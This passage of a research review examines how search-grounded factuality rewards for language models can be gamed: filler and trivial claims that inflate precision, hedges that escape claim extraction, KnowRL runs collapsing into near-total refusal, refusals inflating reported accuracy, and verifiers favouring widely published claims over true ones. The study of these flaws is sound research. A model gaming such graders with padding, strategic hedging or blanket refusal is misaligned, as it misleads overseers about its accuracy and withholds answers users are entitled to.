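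This reproduction can't show whether the reward teaches a model to write filler, because its reinforcement learning had so little effect. Over five successive blocks of 80 steps in the shortened run, the average reward went from 0.704 to 0.718, while the reward for single batches fluctuated by as much as 0.9. With so small a rise, the policy had little chance to learn filler from the reward.

The stronger causal evidence comes from an ablation by Chen and colleagues, who trained the same starting model on several versions of the reward. Adding the detail term to the precision term raised precision and the number of supported claims. They attributed the increases to correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question, and the answers did worse with a judge model. Replacing the detail term with the relevance term largely reversed this. Since only the reward differed, it probably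 caused the drift. The size of the effect is unknown, because they did not count irrelevant claims and a judge's preferences also depend on qualities other than relevance. Running a relevance filter on answers to the same prompts before and after a full training run would give a direct estimate.

### Repeated and trivial claims

Fragments and repeated claims can earn undeserved credit, as off-topic facts do. In a FactGRPO biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore's extractor took bare song titles such as "One Moment More" as claims, and the verifier marked them supported but rejected the sentence that introduced the list. For Beavers, the extractor listed "was a community leader" twice, with a grammatical error in the second copy, and both copies counted. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two annotators agreed that 24 of the 300 items sampled as claims were not claims.

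*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) shows that credit under FActScore also depends on how the extractor splits a sentence. One sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins can yield the claim that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, the same claim without the year, the claim without the year or the mission, and just "Michael Collins was a pilot". Each claim implies the next, so a document that supports the first supports all four.

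That example comes from *CORE*, in which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model could raise its score with such material. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on two kinds of bad biography. Uninformative biographies contained statements such as "Adil Rami exist as a person", and repetitive ones paraphrased a single easy fact many times. The table gives the resulting precision with and without the paper's proposed filter.

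| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

Under the unfiltered graders, the uninformative and repetitive biographies scored far above the normal ones. Even the much weaker GPT-2 reached 82.2% on FActScore with uninformative text. It scored only 35.4% with repetition, probably because repetition helps only if the model knows at least one true fact about the person.

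Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also took normal biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims and appended repetitive sentences. Adding fewer than ten sentences raised the corrupted biography's FActScore above the original's.

These experiments show a flaw in the graders, but they don't show that a policy learned to exploit it from a reward. The models wrote empty text because the researchers trained them on examples of it. Repetition even became less common when Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with FactAlign's method, which favours answers with a high F1@100. The share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. VeriScore may also be less vulnerable to the emptiest statements, because it is meant to extract only verifiable claims.

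### What filters can remove

CORE sits between extraction and verification, and chooses which claims the verifier will see. A language model trained to recognize implication first compares every pair of claims. CORE then solves a small optimization problem:

maximize Σ w_i · x_i, where x_i + x_j ≤ 1 if claim i implies claim j or the reverse

x_i is 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 otherwise. The second condition removes duplicates, since paraphrases imply each other. Another condition requires that a set share of the kept claims follow from the sentences they came from.

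The weight w_i measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial things about the subject. For biographies, the list of trivial statements includes "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". The weight is

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

where h ranges over that list. A claim that is 99% likely given one of the trivial statements has a weight of about 0.01, while a claim that is at most 10% likely given any of them has a weight of at least 2.3. CORE subtracts a small constant from every weight, so a claim that follows from a trivial statement ends up below zero and drops out.

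If an answer says both "born in Oslo" and "born in Norway", CORE normally keeps only the Oslo claim, which is less predictable. A wrong city then earns nothing, even if the country is right. The same rule stops a model from getting partial credit by listing every possibility. If an answer says that a coin lands heads and tails, and also states each outcome as a separate claim, it scores 0 instead of 50%.

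CORE still leaves an incentive to be vague. If an answer says only "born in Norway", CORE has no stronger claim to keep instead, and the vague claim counts as much as "born in Oslo" would have. This is because the weights determine which claims CORE keeps, not how much each kept claim adds to the score. Off-topic facts can also survive. "Gertrude Jekyll was a garden designer" does not follow from "Diego Suarez is a person", and it duplicates nothing else in the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues offer an optional factor that sets a claim's weight to zero if a model judges its sentence irrelevant, but the judge's mistakes would then affect the reward. They tested CORE on finished texts, whereas a policy trained with it could also learn to exploit errors in the implication model.

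A relevance check alone would not be enough either. SAFE already had one in these tests, and the uninformative biographies still scored 84.8%, because claims like "Adil Rami exist as a person" are relevant to their subject.

Another option is to grade claims by importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label every claim in a set of answers as vital, okay or less important to the question. For questions with a single correct answer, a normal paragraph contained an average of 22.4 claims, of which only 4.3 were vital and 10.4 were less important. Deleting the most important information from each answer barely changed FActScore, which went from 82.6% to 82.8%. Falsifying that information instead lowered FActScore to 76.6%, and lowered precision over the vital claims alone from 72.8% to 48.7%.

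Such labels would make background facts worth less, but they are harder to assign for open-ended requests. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace. They also leave open how much weight each level of importance should get.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) builds a similar idea into the training reward. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a grader scores each answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt. That score measures recall, so a model can raise it by padding its answers. The paper's method, FORK, adds a precision term that requires each unit of the answer to be necessary and factually correct. It uses the rubric to judge necessity and a language model to judge correctness, and it outperformed other rubric-based methods in the paper's experiments. A search-grounded reward would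 need a rubric for each prompt to do the same, because search results can support a claim that is irrelevant to the prompt.

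## When do hedging and refusal become ways to collect reward?

A hedged statement such as "Mary I may have been born in 1515" gives the same year as the unhedged version but commits the writer to less, and a refusal commits the writer to nothing. Both often help readers when the model is unsure. Whether they also raise the reward depends on how the grader scores them.

### One uncertain fact in four forms

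Suppose a model is unsure of Mary's birth year and leans towards 1515, while most pages the search finds give 1516. The table shows what could happen if the model handled the year in each of four ways. The contradiction rule has no extraction step that could remove the hedge. The last column assumes the rest of the answer contradicts nothing.

| Wording | Claim after extraction | Support rule | Contradiction rule |
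|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in 1515" | The same statement | Counts against the answer | 0 |
| "She may have been born in 1515" | The flat statement | Counts against the answer | 0 or 1, depending on how the verifier reads "may" |
| | The hedged statement | Depends on how the verifier reads "may" | |
| | None | No effect | |
| "Some sources say she was born in 1515" | The flat statement | Counts against the answer | 0 or 1, depending on how the verifier reads the attribution |
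| | A claim about sources | Could count in its favour if any page gives 1515 | |
| | None | No effect | |
| No year given | None | No effect | 1 |

The size of the effect depends on the formula. If the answer has ten other claims, eight of them supported, the scores are:

| What happens to the birth year | S/T | S/(T + 1) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted and supported | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
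| Not extracted | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Extracted and not supported | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Under plain precision, a hedge that keeps the year from being extracted raises the expected score whenever the unhedged claim has less than an 80% chance of being supported. The threshold is 73% under the smoothed formula and 27% under F1@20. Omitting the year would have the same effect on the score, but the hedged version still shows the reader a year that may be false.

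### What the graders do with a hedge

Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state with "all necessary modifiers", such as spatial, temporal and relative clauses. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster grader based on VeriScore, quotes the definition with the added condition that the claim should be verifiable using reliable external sources. Neither version specifies how to treat a claim hedged with "may". A birth is an event, but a sentence saying that one may have happened reports only a possibility, so an extractor could reasonably keep the hedge, remove it or skip the sentence.

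Subjective statements, which VeriScore is meant to skip, are a clearer case. FActScore and SAFE try to extract everything, and in a comparison with VeriScore, SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim. VeriScore's extractor often returns nothing. "No verifiable claim" was the correct output for almost a third of the examples Song and colleagues used to train their open version. A policy might therefore keep an uncertain fact from being checked by presenting it as an impression or an opinion, though this is only a prediction from the grader's design.

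Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, prompted a judge model to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of evidence. The last label exempts opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. An answer passes if every sentence is supported or exempt, so an answer made up entirely of disclaimers passes.

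When a hedge does remain in an extracted claim, even people can find its meaning hard to judge. Three annotators checked the same 50 claims for Song and colleagues and disagreed on nine, partly over whether "could" in the evidence supported "can" in the claim. An attribution to unnamed sources might also fail for being too general, as a claim about "a systematic review" did because it didn't identify the review.

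These details show that a hedge can change the score, but not that policies learn to hedge as a result. The training studies by Wang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Amatya and colleagues measured refusals, claims or answer length, but not hedges. The evidence on refusals is more direct.

### When refusing scores higher than answering

For a short question, let r_c, r_w and r_a be the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p · r_c + (1 − p) · r_w on average. Refusing is better when

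p < (r_a − r_w)/(r_c − r_w)

KnowRL, the reinforcement-learning method for short questions that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. Wang and colleagues give only 0.1 for a refusal. The last column of the table converts each threshold to c, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, using the earlier rule that an answer is worthwhile if p > c/(1 + c).

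| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Refuse if p is below | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| No credit for refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KnowRL's real threshold is somewhat lower because a wrong answer that isn't a refusal also earns credit for the share f of facts in its reasoning that pass a check. The threshold is (2 − f)/(3 − f), which falls from 0.67 to 0.5 as f rises from 0 to 1. The reward's correctness term uses reference answers instead of search results, so experiments with KnowRL mainly test the effect of rewarding refusals.

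Search-grounded rewards for long answers also score refusals, sometimes by accident. A refusal with no claims scores 0 under S/(T + 1) and F1@K, and 1 under the contradiction rule. Wang and colleagues give a long answer 1 if all its claims are supported and 0 otherwise, then subtract up to 0.2 for thin content and up to 0.2 for bad formatting. By that formula, a cleanly formatted refusal would score about 0.8. A full answer scores 1 only if it is flawless, so it earns more than a refusal on average only if its chance of being flawless is above 80%. Before training, Qwen3-4B made about 17 claims per biography. Even if each claim had an independent 98% chance of being supported, all 17 would be supported only 71% of the time.

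After training, the Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography prompts. Wang and colleagues count a refusal with no claims as a correct response. Their main result is that the share of fully correct responses rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals could account for as many as 30 of those 44 points.

### KnowRL's collapse into refusal

Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL five times, varying the learning rate and whether the run included a cold start. A cold start is supervised training before reinforcement learning, and the full method includes it. They varied the learning rate because the published code uses one ten times higher than the paper does. The table shows the percentage of answers that were refusals at three stages of training.

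| Cold start | Settings | First fifth | Third fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paper | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No | Paper | 7.2 | 33.7 | 96.8 |
| No | Paper, with a bug in the factuality term fixed | 7.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| No | Published code | 65.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Yes | Published code | 0.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |

Four runs ended with the model refusing almost everything, and answers shrank from 344 tokens to 89. Only the run that followed the paper's full recipe kept answering. Amatya and colleagues attribute the difference to the cold start and the learning rate, because fixing the factuality term did not prevent the collapse.

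The policy in the stable run could have scored higher by refusing, so the run's stability does not show that the reward favours answering. Its average reward was about −0.64, while a refusal earns at least 0 even with the maximum formatting penalty. Refusals were rare, though, and at a rate of 0.2%, only about one in sixty GRPO groups of eight would contain one. A low learning rate would also slow any drift towards refusing. The run lasted only 150 steps, so it's unclear whether a longer one would have stayed stable.

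FAITH also depends on what the policy samples. Its reward gives credit for appropriate refusals, and its estimator classed 17% to 56% of the test questions as unknown to the model. In the reproduction, the trained model almost never refused. Supervised training had taught it to give short answers to everything, which probably left few refusals to reinforce.

KnowRL's released model shows how refusals can distort a reported gain. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions with short answers. The paper's accuracy measure excludes refusals.

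| | Before KnowRL | Released KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 (10.2%) | 465 (93.0%) |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Average KnowRL correctness reward | −0.74 | 0.87 |

Accuracy almost tripled, to 5.7%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. With only 35 attempts, one correct answer more or fewer would have changed accuracy to 8.6% or 2.9%. The result is weak evidence that the model chose which questions to attempt, since 35 of the original attempts picked at random would contain 0.7 correct answers on average. But a program that always replied "I don't know" would earn a correctness reward of 1, more than either model.

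The new behaviour may still be better for users on this benchmark. It removed 407 wrong answers and only seven correct ones, which is worthwhile unless wrong answers do almost no harm. Refusing is sensible here because the model rarely answers correctly, but that would not justify refusing questions it usually gets right.

### The case for rewarding refusals

A calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, should abstain when the expected harm of a wrong answer outweighs the expected benefit of a correct one. But if a reward treats a refusal like a wrong answer, any guess with a chance of being right, even 1%, has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. S/(T + 1) and F1@K also favor guessing in long answers, because a single supported claim scores higher than a refusal.

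The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method, FactGRPO, contains an apparent example of guessing. Out of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the untrained Llama model attempted 188 and got 34 right, while FactGRPO attempted 586 and got 52 right. Wrong answers therefore rose from 154 to 534, with only 18 more right answers. However, the supervised stage had already raised attempts to 584 before reinforcement learning began, so these figures don't show that the reward taught the model to guess.

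Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that rewarding refusals can help. They trained without a KL penalty on data that included trivia questions and unanswerable mathematics problems. The table compares Qwen3-4B before and after the version of training that graded only final answers. I calculated the unattempted share from the other two columns.

| Benchmark | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
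|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 33.7% → 41.2% | 65.9% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 40.0% |
| SimpleQA | 2.7% → 0.7% | 70.6% → 5.0% | 26.7% → 94.3% |

On TriviaQA, declining 40% of the questions at random would have cut the share answered correctly to about 20%. That share rose instead, so the model must have become more selective, more accurate on the questions it attempted, or both. The SimpleQA result looks more like the KnowRL result, but the model's original success rate on SimpleQA was well below the 10% threshold, so this reward should produce mass refusal there.

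Refusing was also easier to learn than answering correctly. During training of a second model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers fell sharply before step 40, but accuracy rose substantially only after that. If training stopped early, the model could therefore refuse much more often without answering many more questions correctly.

The caution could also depend on the prompt. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know." When they left it out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

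### Calibration-Aware Generation

When a model knows part of an answer, refusing the whole question withholds that part too. Luo and colleagues' step-labelling method, Calibration-Aware Generation (May 2026), aims to filter out only the unreliable parts. GPT-5 rewrites the training answers under instructions to state reliable material without hedging and to soften or omit the rest. Smaller models can then go through a further stage of learning from a larger trained model.

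The main comparison included a method that trains models to abstain and two reinforcement-learning rewards. The rewards were the three-term VeriScore reward and Binary RAR, the contradiction reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The table gives averages over five long-answer benchmarks and shows results for Calibration-Aware Generation after only its supervised stage.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: precision | Recall | F1@K | Qwen3-8B: precision | Recall | F1@K |
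|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Abstention | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |

Calibration-Aware Generation had the highest precision and F1@K for both models. Recall rose for Llama but fell by six points for Qwen. The further training stage raised Qwen's recall to 76.8 and its F1@K to 70.6.

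The fall in precision from 62.9 to 26.7 in the abstention result probably comes mostly from scoring refusals as zero, since declining a question adds no false claims. A grader that left refusals out could have ranked the same model much higher.

Luo and colleagues derive their cut-off for reliable steps from the same trade-off as the rule p > c/(1 + c). They tried cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.6 and got the best results at around 0.4 to 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 implies that a false statement does two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. But they chose it for its VeriScore results, not by judging how much errors harm readers.

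The method links hedging to evidence, as honest hedging requires. But its evaluation can't fully confirm that it works, because VeriScore supplies both the training labels and the final scores. If VeriScore's extractor skips softened statements, precision could rise even when a doubtful statement stays in the answer. Answers became much shorter, which suggests that the models mostly omitted doubtful statements, but the published scores don't separate softening from omission.

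### Telling an honest hedge from gaming

Hedging is honest if the strength of each hedge reflects how often statements hedged that way are true. A model that hedges true and false statements equally often to protect its score is gaming the reward. To tell which a model is doing, we can group its statements by wording and check how many in each group are true. Here are two invented models that each make 100 statements, 60 of them true, and hedge 50 of the 100 with "may".

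| Model | True among flat statements | True among hedged statements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hedging | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Even hedging | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Readers can use the honest model's wording to decide what to check, but not the other model's, because its "may" carries no information. A model can also hedge too much even when the claims it hedges are the ones less likely to be true. If 98% of its flat statements and 85% of its "may" statements are true, the "may" is informative but makes the hedged statements sound much less reliable than they are.

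Which pattern a reward encourages should depend on the grader. If the extractor strips hedges, they don't affect the score, so the reward does not train the model to use them well. If the verifier accepts almost any statement with "may" in it, hedging everything scores best. If the extractor skips hedged statements, hedging the less reliable claims raises the score, but a reward based on precision alone encourages too much hedging. In the earlier example of five claims with chances of support from 0.95 down to 0.3, the highest-scoring policy would state only the safest claim flatly and give the 90% claim the same "may" as the 30% claim. Counting hedges before and after training could test these predictions.

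The same test works for refusals if researchers make the model answer the questions it declined. Its accuracy should be clearly lower on those questions than on the ones it chose to attempt. Models do seem to have usable information about which questions they can answer. In the reproduction of FAITH, the model was right more than twice as often on questions classed as "known" as on those classed as "unknown", although it refused neither kind.

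Wang and colleagues suggest training a model to use a firm tone when it is confident, a tentative tone when it is fairly confident, and a refusal when its confidence is low. They note that this needs a reward that can measure confidence. One standard option is to have the model state a probability q for each claim and score it by

1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The expected score is highest when q equals the claim's real chance of being true, so neither overconfidence nor blanket hedging pays. In a search-grounded reward, however, y would record whether the verifier found support. The model would then do best by stating its chance of being supported, and would learn to sound doubtful about true facts that the search tends to miss.

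## Does the reward favour what is widely published over what is true?

A verifier compares a claim with documents, which can leave out true things and repeat false ones. The table shows how one claim affects the reward in the four possible cases. The contradiction rule grades the whole answer, so its entries in the table assume that the rest of the answer doesn't contradict the documents.

| | Documents support the claim | Documents do not support the claim |
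|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | Support rule: counts in the answer's favour. Contradiction rule: 1 | Support rule: counts against the answer. Contradiction rule: 1 if the documents are silent, 0 if they contradict it |
| Claim is false | Support rule: counts in the answer's favour. Contradiction rule: 1 | Support rule: counts against the answer. Contradiction rule: 1 if the documents are silent, 0 if they contradict it |

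The two rows are the same because, once the documents are fixed, the truth of the claim does not affect the reward under either rule. The reward favours true claims only because documents support them more often than false ones, and how much more often depends on the subject.

Suppose a claim has probability p of being true. If s_t is the chance that the verifier finds support for it when it is true, and s_f is the chance when it is false, its expected credit under the support rule is

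p · s_t + (1 − p) · s_f

In an invented example, a model writing a biography could mention a national award, which many pages discuss (s_t = 0.9, s_f = 0.05), or the person's village school, which few pages do (s_t = 0.3, s_f = 0.02). If the model is 60% sure of the award and 95% sure of the school, the expected credit is 0.56 for the award and 0.29 for the school. In an answer with a precision of 50%, adding the award would therefore raise expected precision and adding the school would lower it, even though the model is surer of the school.

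GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the model doesn't learn anything merely from scoring low on obscure people. The reward does give it an incentive to include the well-documented facts about a person.

The contradiction rule, by contrast, penalises guesses less often when the facts are poorly documented. Suppose pages would contradict a false claim about the award 80% of the time, but a false claim about the school only 10% of the time. If the model gives each claim a 60% chance of being true, mentioning the award has a 32% chance of making the whole answer fail, compared with 4% for the school.

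A true claim can also lack support without being obscure. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Few people would doubt it, but supporting it from documents would mean checking every president's occupations.

### A misconception under both rules

Many people wrongly believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. The next table compares this myth with the correct statement, that humans use all of their brains, for different sets of search results.

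| Pages returned | Myth, support rule | Truth, support rule | Myth, contradiction rule | Truth, contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pages that correct the myth | Against | In favour | 0 | 1 |
| Only pages that repeat the myth | In favour | Against | 1 | 0 |
| Both kinds | Against | Against | 0 | 0 |
| No page on the subject | Against | Against | 1 | 1 |

The third row is for a strict verifier that gives no credit when the evidence conflicts. The model would then do best to leave the subject out.

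Well-known myths may be the least dangerous, because somebody has usually written a correction. Menick and colleagues asked their system, GopherCite, what percentage of the brain people use. It correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth. When they asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. They point out that a true answer is hard to support unless some page states that the drink cannot make wings grow.

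GopherCite is a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that reads Google results and backs its answer with an exact quotation. The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common falsehood. Human raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.4% to be truthful. The original Gopher model, answering without quotations, was truthful 31.0% of the time. Gopher also gave informative answers less often (82.2%, against 96.9% for GopherCite), so some of the difference in truthfulness may come from GopherCite avoiding fewer questions.

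This is good evidence that support and truth can diverge widely on questions chosen to provoke misconceptions. It is weaker evidence about training, because the tested version had gone through supervised training, and a reward model trained on human preferences then picked the best of 16 answers. Some of the errors came from satire and fiction. For example, the answer that firemen burn houses containing controversial books was based on a description of *Fahrenheit 451*.

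### How much the evidence source matters

If the reward depends on documents, changing them can change which answers score well. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims with the same verifier but replaced the web results with passages from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Precision fell by about twenty points, and the ranking of the methods changed.

When claims were checked against Wikipedia instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and its supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Across the methods, Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Most of the claims that lost credit therefore have support somewhere, but not in the person's own article.

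FactGRPO and FLAME moved from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Someone choosing between these models could conclude that training had helped or that it hadn't, depending on the source.

Two other results suggest caution about the size of this effect. Human annotators confirmed only 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections in the Wikipedia check, so some of the changed verdicts were probably mistakes. Amatya and colleagues also tested FactAlign's released model against its starting model. The gain in F1@100 was 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 points with an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages, so using Wikipedia instead of the web apparently made little difference to the comparison.

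Designers can try to avoid popular errors by choosing their sources. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* retrieves evidence from a prepared store of documents that it assumes to be reliable. This should leave fewer false claims with support, but a smaller collection also covers fewer subjects. A reward that requires support would then penalise more true claims, and one that penalises only contradicted claims, as that paper's does, would let more fabrications pass. Menick and colleagues doubt that any list of trusted sources could cover every claim of interest, and note that even Wikipedia contains errors.

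### Missed evidence in the human audit

In the human audit by Amatya and colleagues, annotators upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but 65% of its rejections. They judged only whether each claim was supported by the web results they were shown (up to ten), without using their own knowledge or searching further. The lower figure for rejections is therefore not evidence that many rejected claims are obscure truths.

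In the 35% of rejections that the annotators overturned, the verifier therefore missed supporting evidence that was in the search results. If a claim was true but the results didn't mention it, the annotators were supposed to answer "cannot tell", which the analysis counted as agreeing with the rejection. If a claim was false but a page repeated it, they were supposed to mark it as supported, which counted as agreeing with the acceptance. So the audit can't measure how often the reward penalizes obscure claims that are true or favours popular claims that are false.

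The annotations show that, judged by its own evidence, this verifier is more prone to rejecting claims wrongly than to accepting them wrongly. It would also deny credit to true claims with no indexed support, which this comparison doesn't count. Lost credit for true claims therefore looks like the more common problem, although popular errors among the accepted claims also remain uncounted. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the percentages cover only the 203 on which the two annotators agreed, so the percentages don't translate directly into an error rate for whole answers.

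### Conflicting and planted pages

When pages disagree, a verifier might be expected to follow the more trustworthy one. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting sources. The researchers took fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events, from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and made altered copies that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each model saw an original and an altered copy as two tables and had to pick one of the two values. The researchers compared the model's answer probabilities with and without source names to isolate the effect of the source.

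The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media accounts. Among sources of the same type, all of them tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation or the account with more followers. But when the social media table appeared twice, with the same account named both times, all 13 models switched from the government's version to the account's. The repetition moved the answer probabilities by 30 percentage points on average.

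Two different accounts with identical tables had a similar effect, 34 points. When the researchers named both accounts above a single table, the effect was only 6 points. The models were apparently responding much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources behind it. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

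This could matter for a verifier such as VeriScore, which reads up to ten results at once. Websites often copy each other, so the verifier might treat ten copies of one mistaken article as ten confirmations. But the experiment used fictional facts in tables and asked models to choose between two answers, whereas a verifier reads ordinary web text and can reject a claim. When models were also allowed to say that the question couldn't be answered, most still did so in only a minority of cases.

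Researchers have also studied how misleading search results affect people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which US participants and professional fact-checkers judged the same recent news articles. In the first experiment, encouraging participants to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

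The second experiment asked participants to judge an article before and after searching. Among those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had time to appear.

In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results that participants saw. At least one unreliable news site appeared in the results of 38% of people who searched about false articles, compared with 15% of those who searched about true ones. People whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites believed false articles more than the control group did, but people who saw only very reliable sites did not. The researchers didn't assign these results at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that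 unreliable sites caused the higher belief.

They connect the finding to "data voids", topics on which a search returns few credible pages. Low-quality publishers can fill these voids by reusing each other's stories and by promoting distinctive phrases that lead searchers back to the same material. A search-based verifier could retrieve the same pages, especially if it searches with the article's own wording.

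Search doesn't always mislead people. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. One of Aslett and colleagues' experiments also dealt with COVID-19 but found that searching increased belief in false articles by 6.7 points, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The YouTube participants were already sceptical before they searched, which may have affected what they looked for or how they read the results.

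None of these experiments tested whether an automatic factuality verifier accepts false claims from planted pages. Even if a verifier accepted such a claim, the model being trained would learn it from the reward only if the claim sometimes appeared in its sampled answers. A recent hoax might never appear there. Old and widespread errors are a more plausible risk, because the model may have learned them from the same kind of web text that the search returns.

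### What models have learned in training

A small student project at Stanford gives the most direct example of a model moving towards well-known sources. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cite papers that exist. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. If an answer had N references, of which V were valid and I were not, and u was the share of its sentences without a citation, the reward was

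R = (V − 2I)/N − 0.1u

An answer with no references scored −1. On 40 medical questions outside the training data, with four answers to each, the share of invalid references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of valid ones rose from 168 to 287. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of the best-known medical journals, rose from 68 to 89.

On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a relevant study. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol and anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which were real but off-topic. Reward fell more on this question than on any other, and it rose on 30 of the 40 questions, so the example illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show that it is common. Goyal trained each configuration only once. The trained model may also have cited famous papers because they were easier to remember,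 since they appear more often in its training text.

The citation checker also failed to recognize about 7.7% of genuine references in a small test, including conference papers and papers available only as preprints. The reward penalizes these references because the databases cover them poorly. The checker accepted no false references in the same test.

Rewarding agreement with published text can also make a model more truthful. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to prefer answers that quote from sources such as Wikipedia. The training signal measured only quotation, yet the model became more truthful on TruthfulQA. Its answers were slightly less informative overall, which suggests it declined more questions, but a larger share were both truthful and informative. If the source is good enough, training a model to agree with it may correct more misconceptions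 than it introduces.

None of these training experiments shows a policy learning to repeat misconceptions because its search index supports them, but most couldn't have detected it. Goyal's checker tested whether references existed, not whether the medical claims were true. Menick and colleagues trained a version of GopherCite with reinforcement learning, but their TruthfulQA scores are for the supervised version. Chen and colleagues measured factuality with VeriScore, which would count a misconception as correct if the search results supported it.

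The sharp fall in TruthfulQA accuracy in the FactGRPO reproduction does not prove that the reward favours what is widely published over what is true, because the results for each stage suggest another explanation. In the table, the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals.

| Stage | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 | 41.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
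| After supervised training | 23.6% | 36.5% | 39.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.1% | 36.8% | 40.1% |

Nearly all of the fall came before the search-grounded reward had any influence. Reinforcement learning then turned 38 incorrect answers into correct ones and 42 correct answers into incorrect ones, which is no clear change. The final model also gave fewer wrong answers than the untrained one, because it refused far more often. A model that had learned to repeat popular errors should have given more wrong answers. This run was shortened, though, so a full-length one might still teach the model some misconceptions.

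## Can a model learn to word claims for the checker's searches?

The documents a verifier reads depend on a search query, and the policy's wording can shape that query. Two sentences with the same meaning may therefore retrieve different evidence and earn different rewards. A policy could learn to prefer the higher-scoring wording without becoming more accurate. This is still a prediction. The experiments below show that wording affects searches and verdicts, but none shows a policy learning to exploit the search.

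### How three systems form a query

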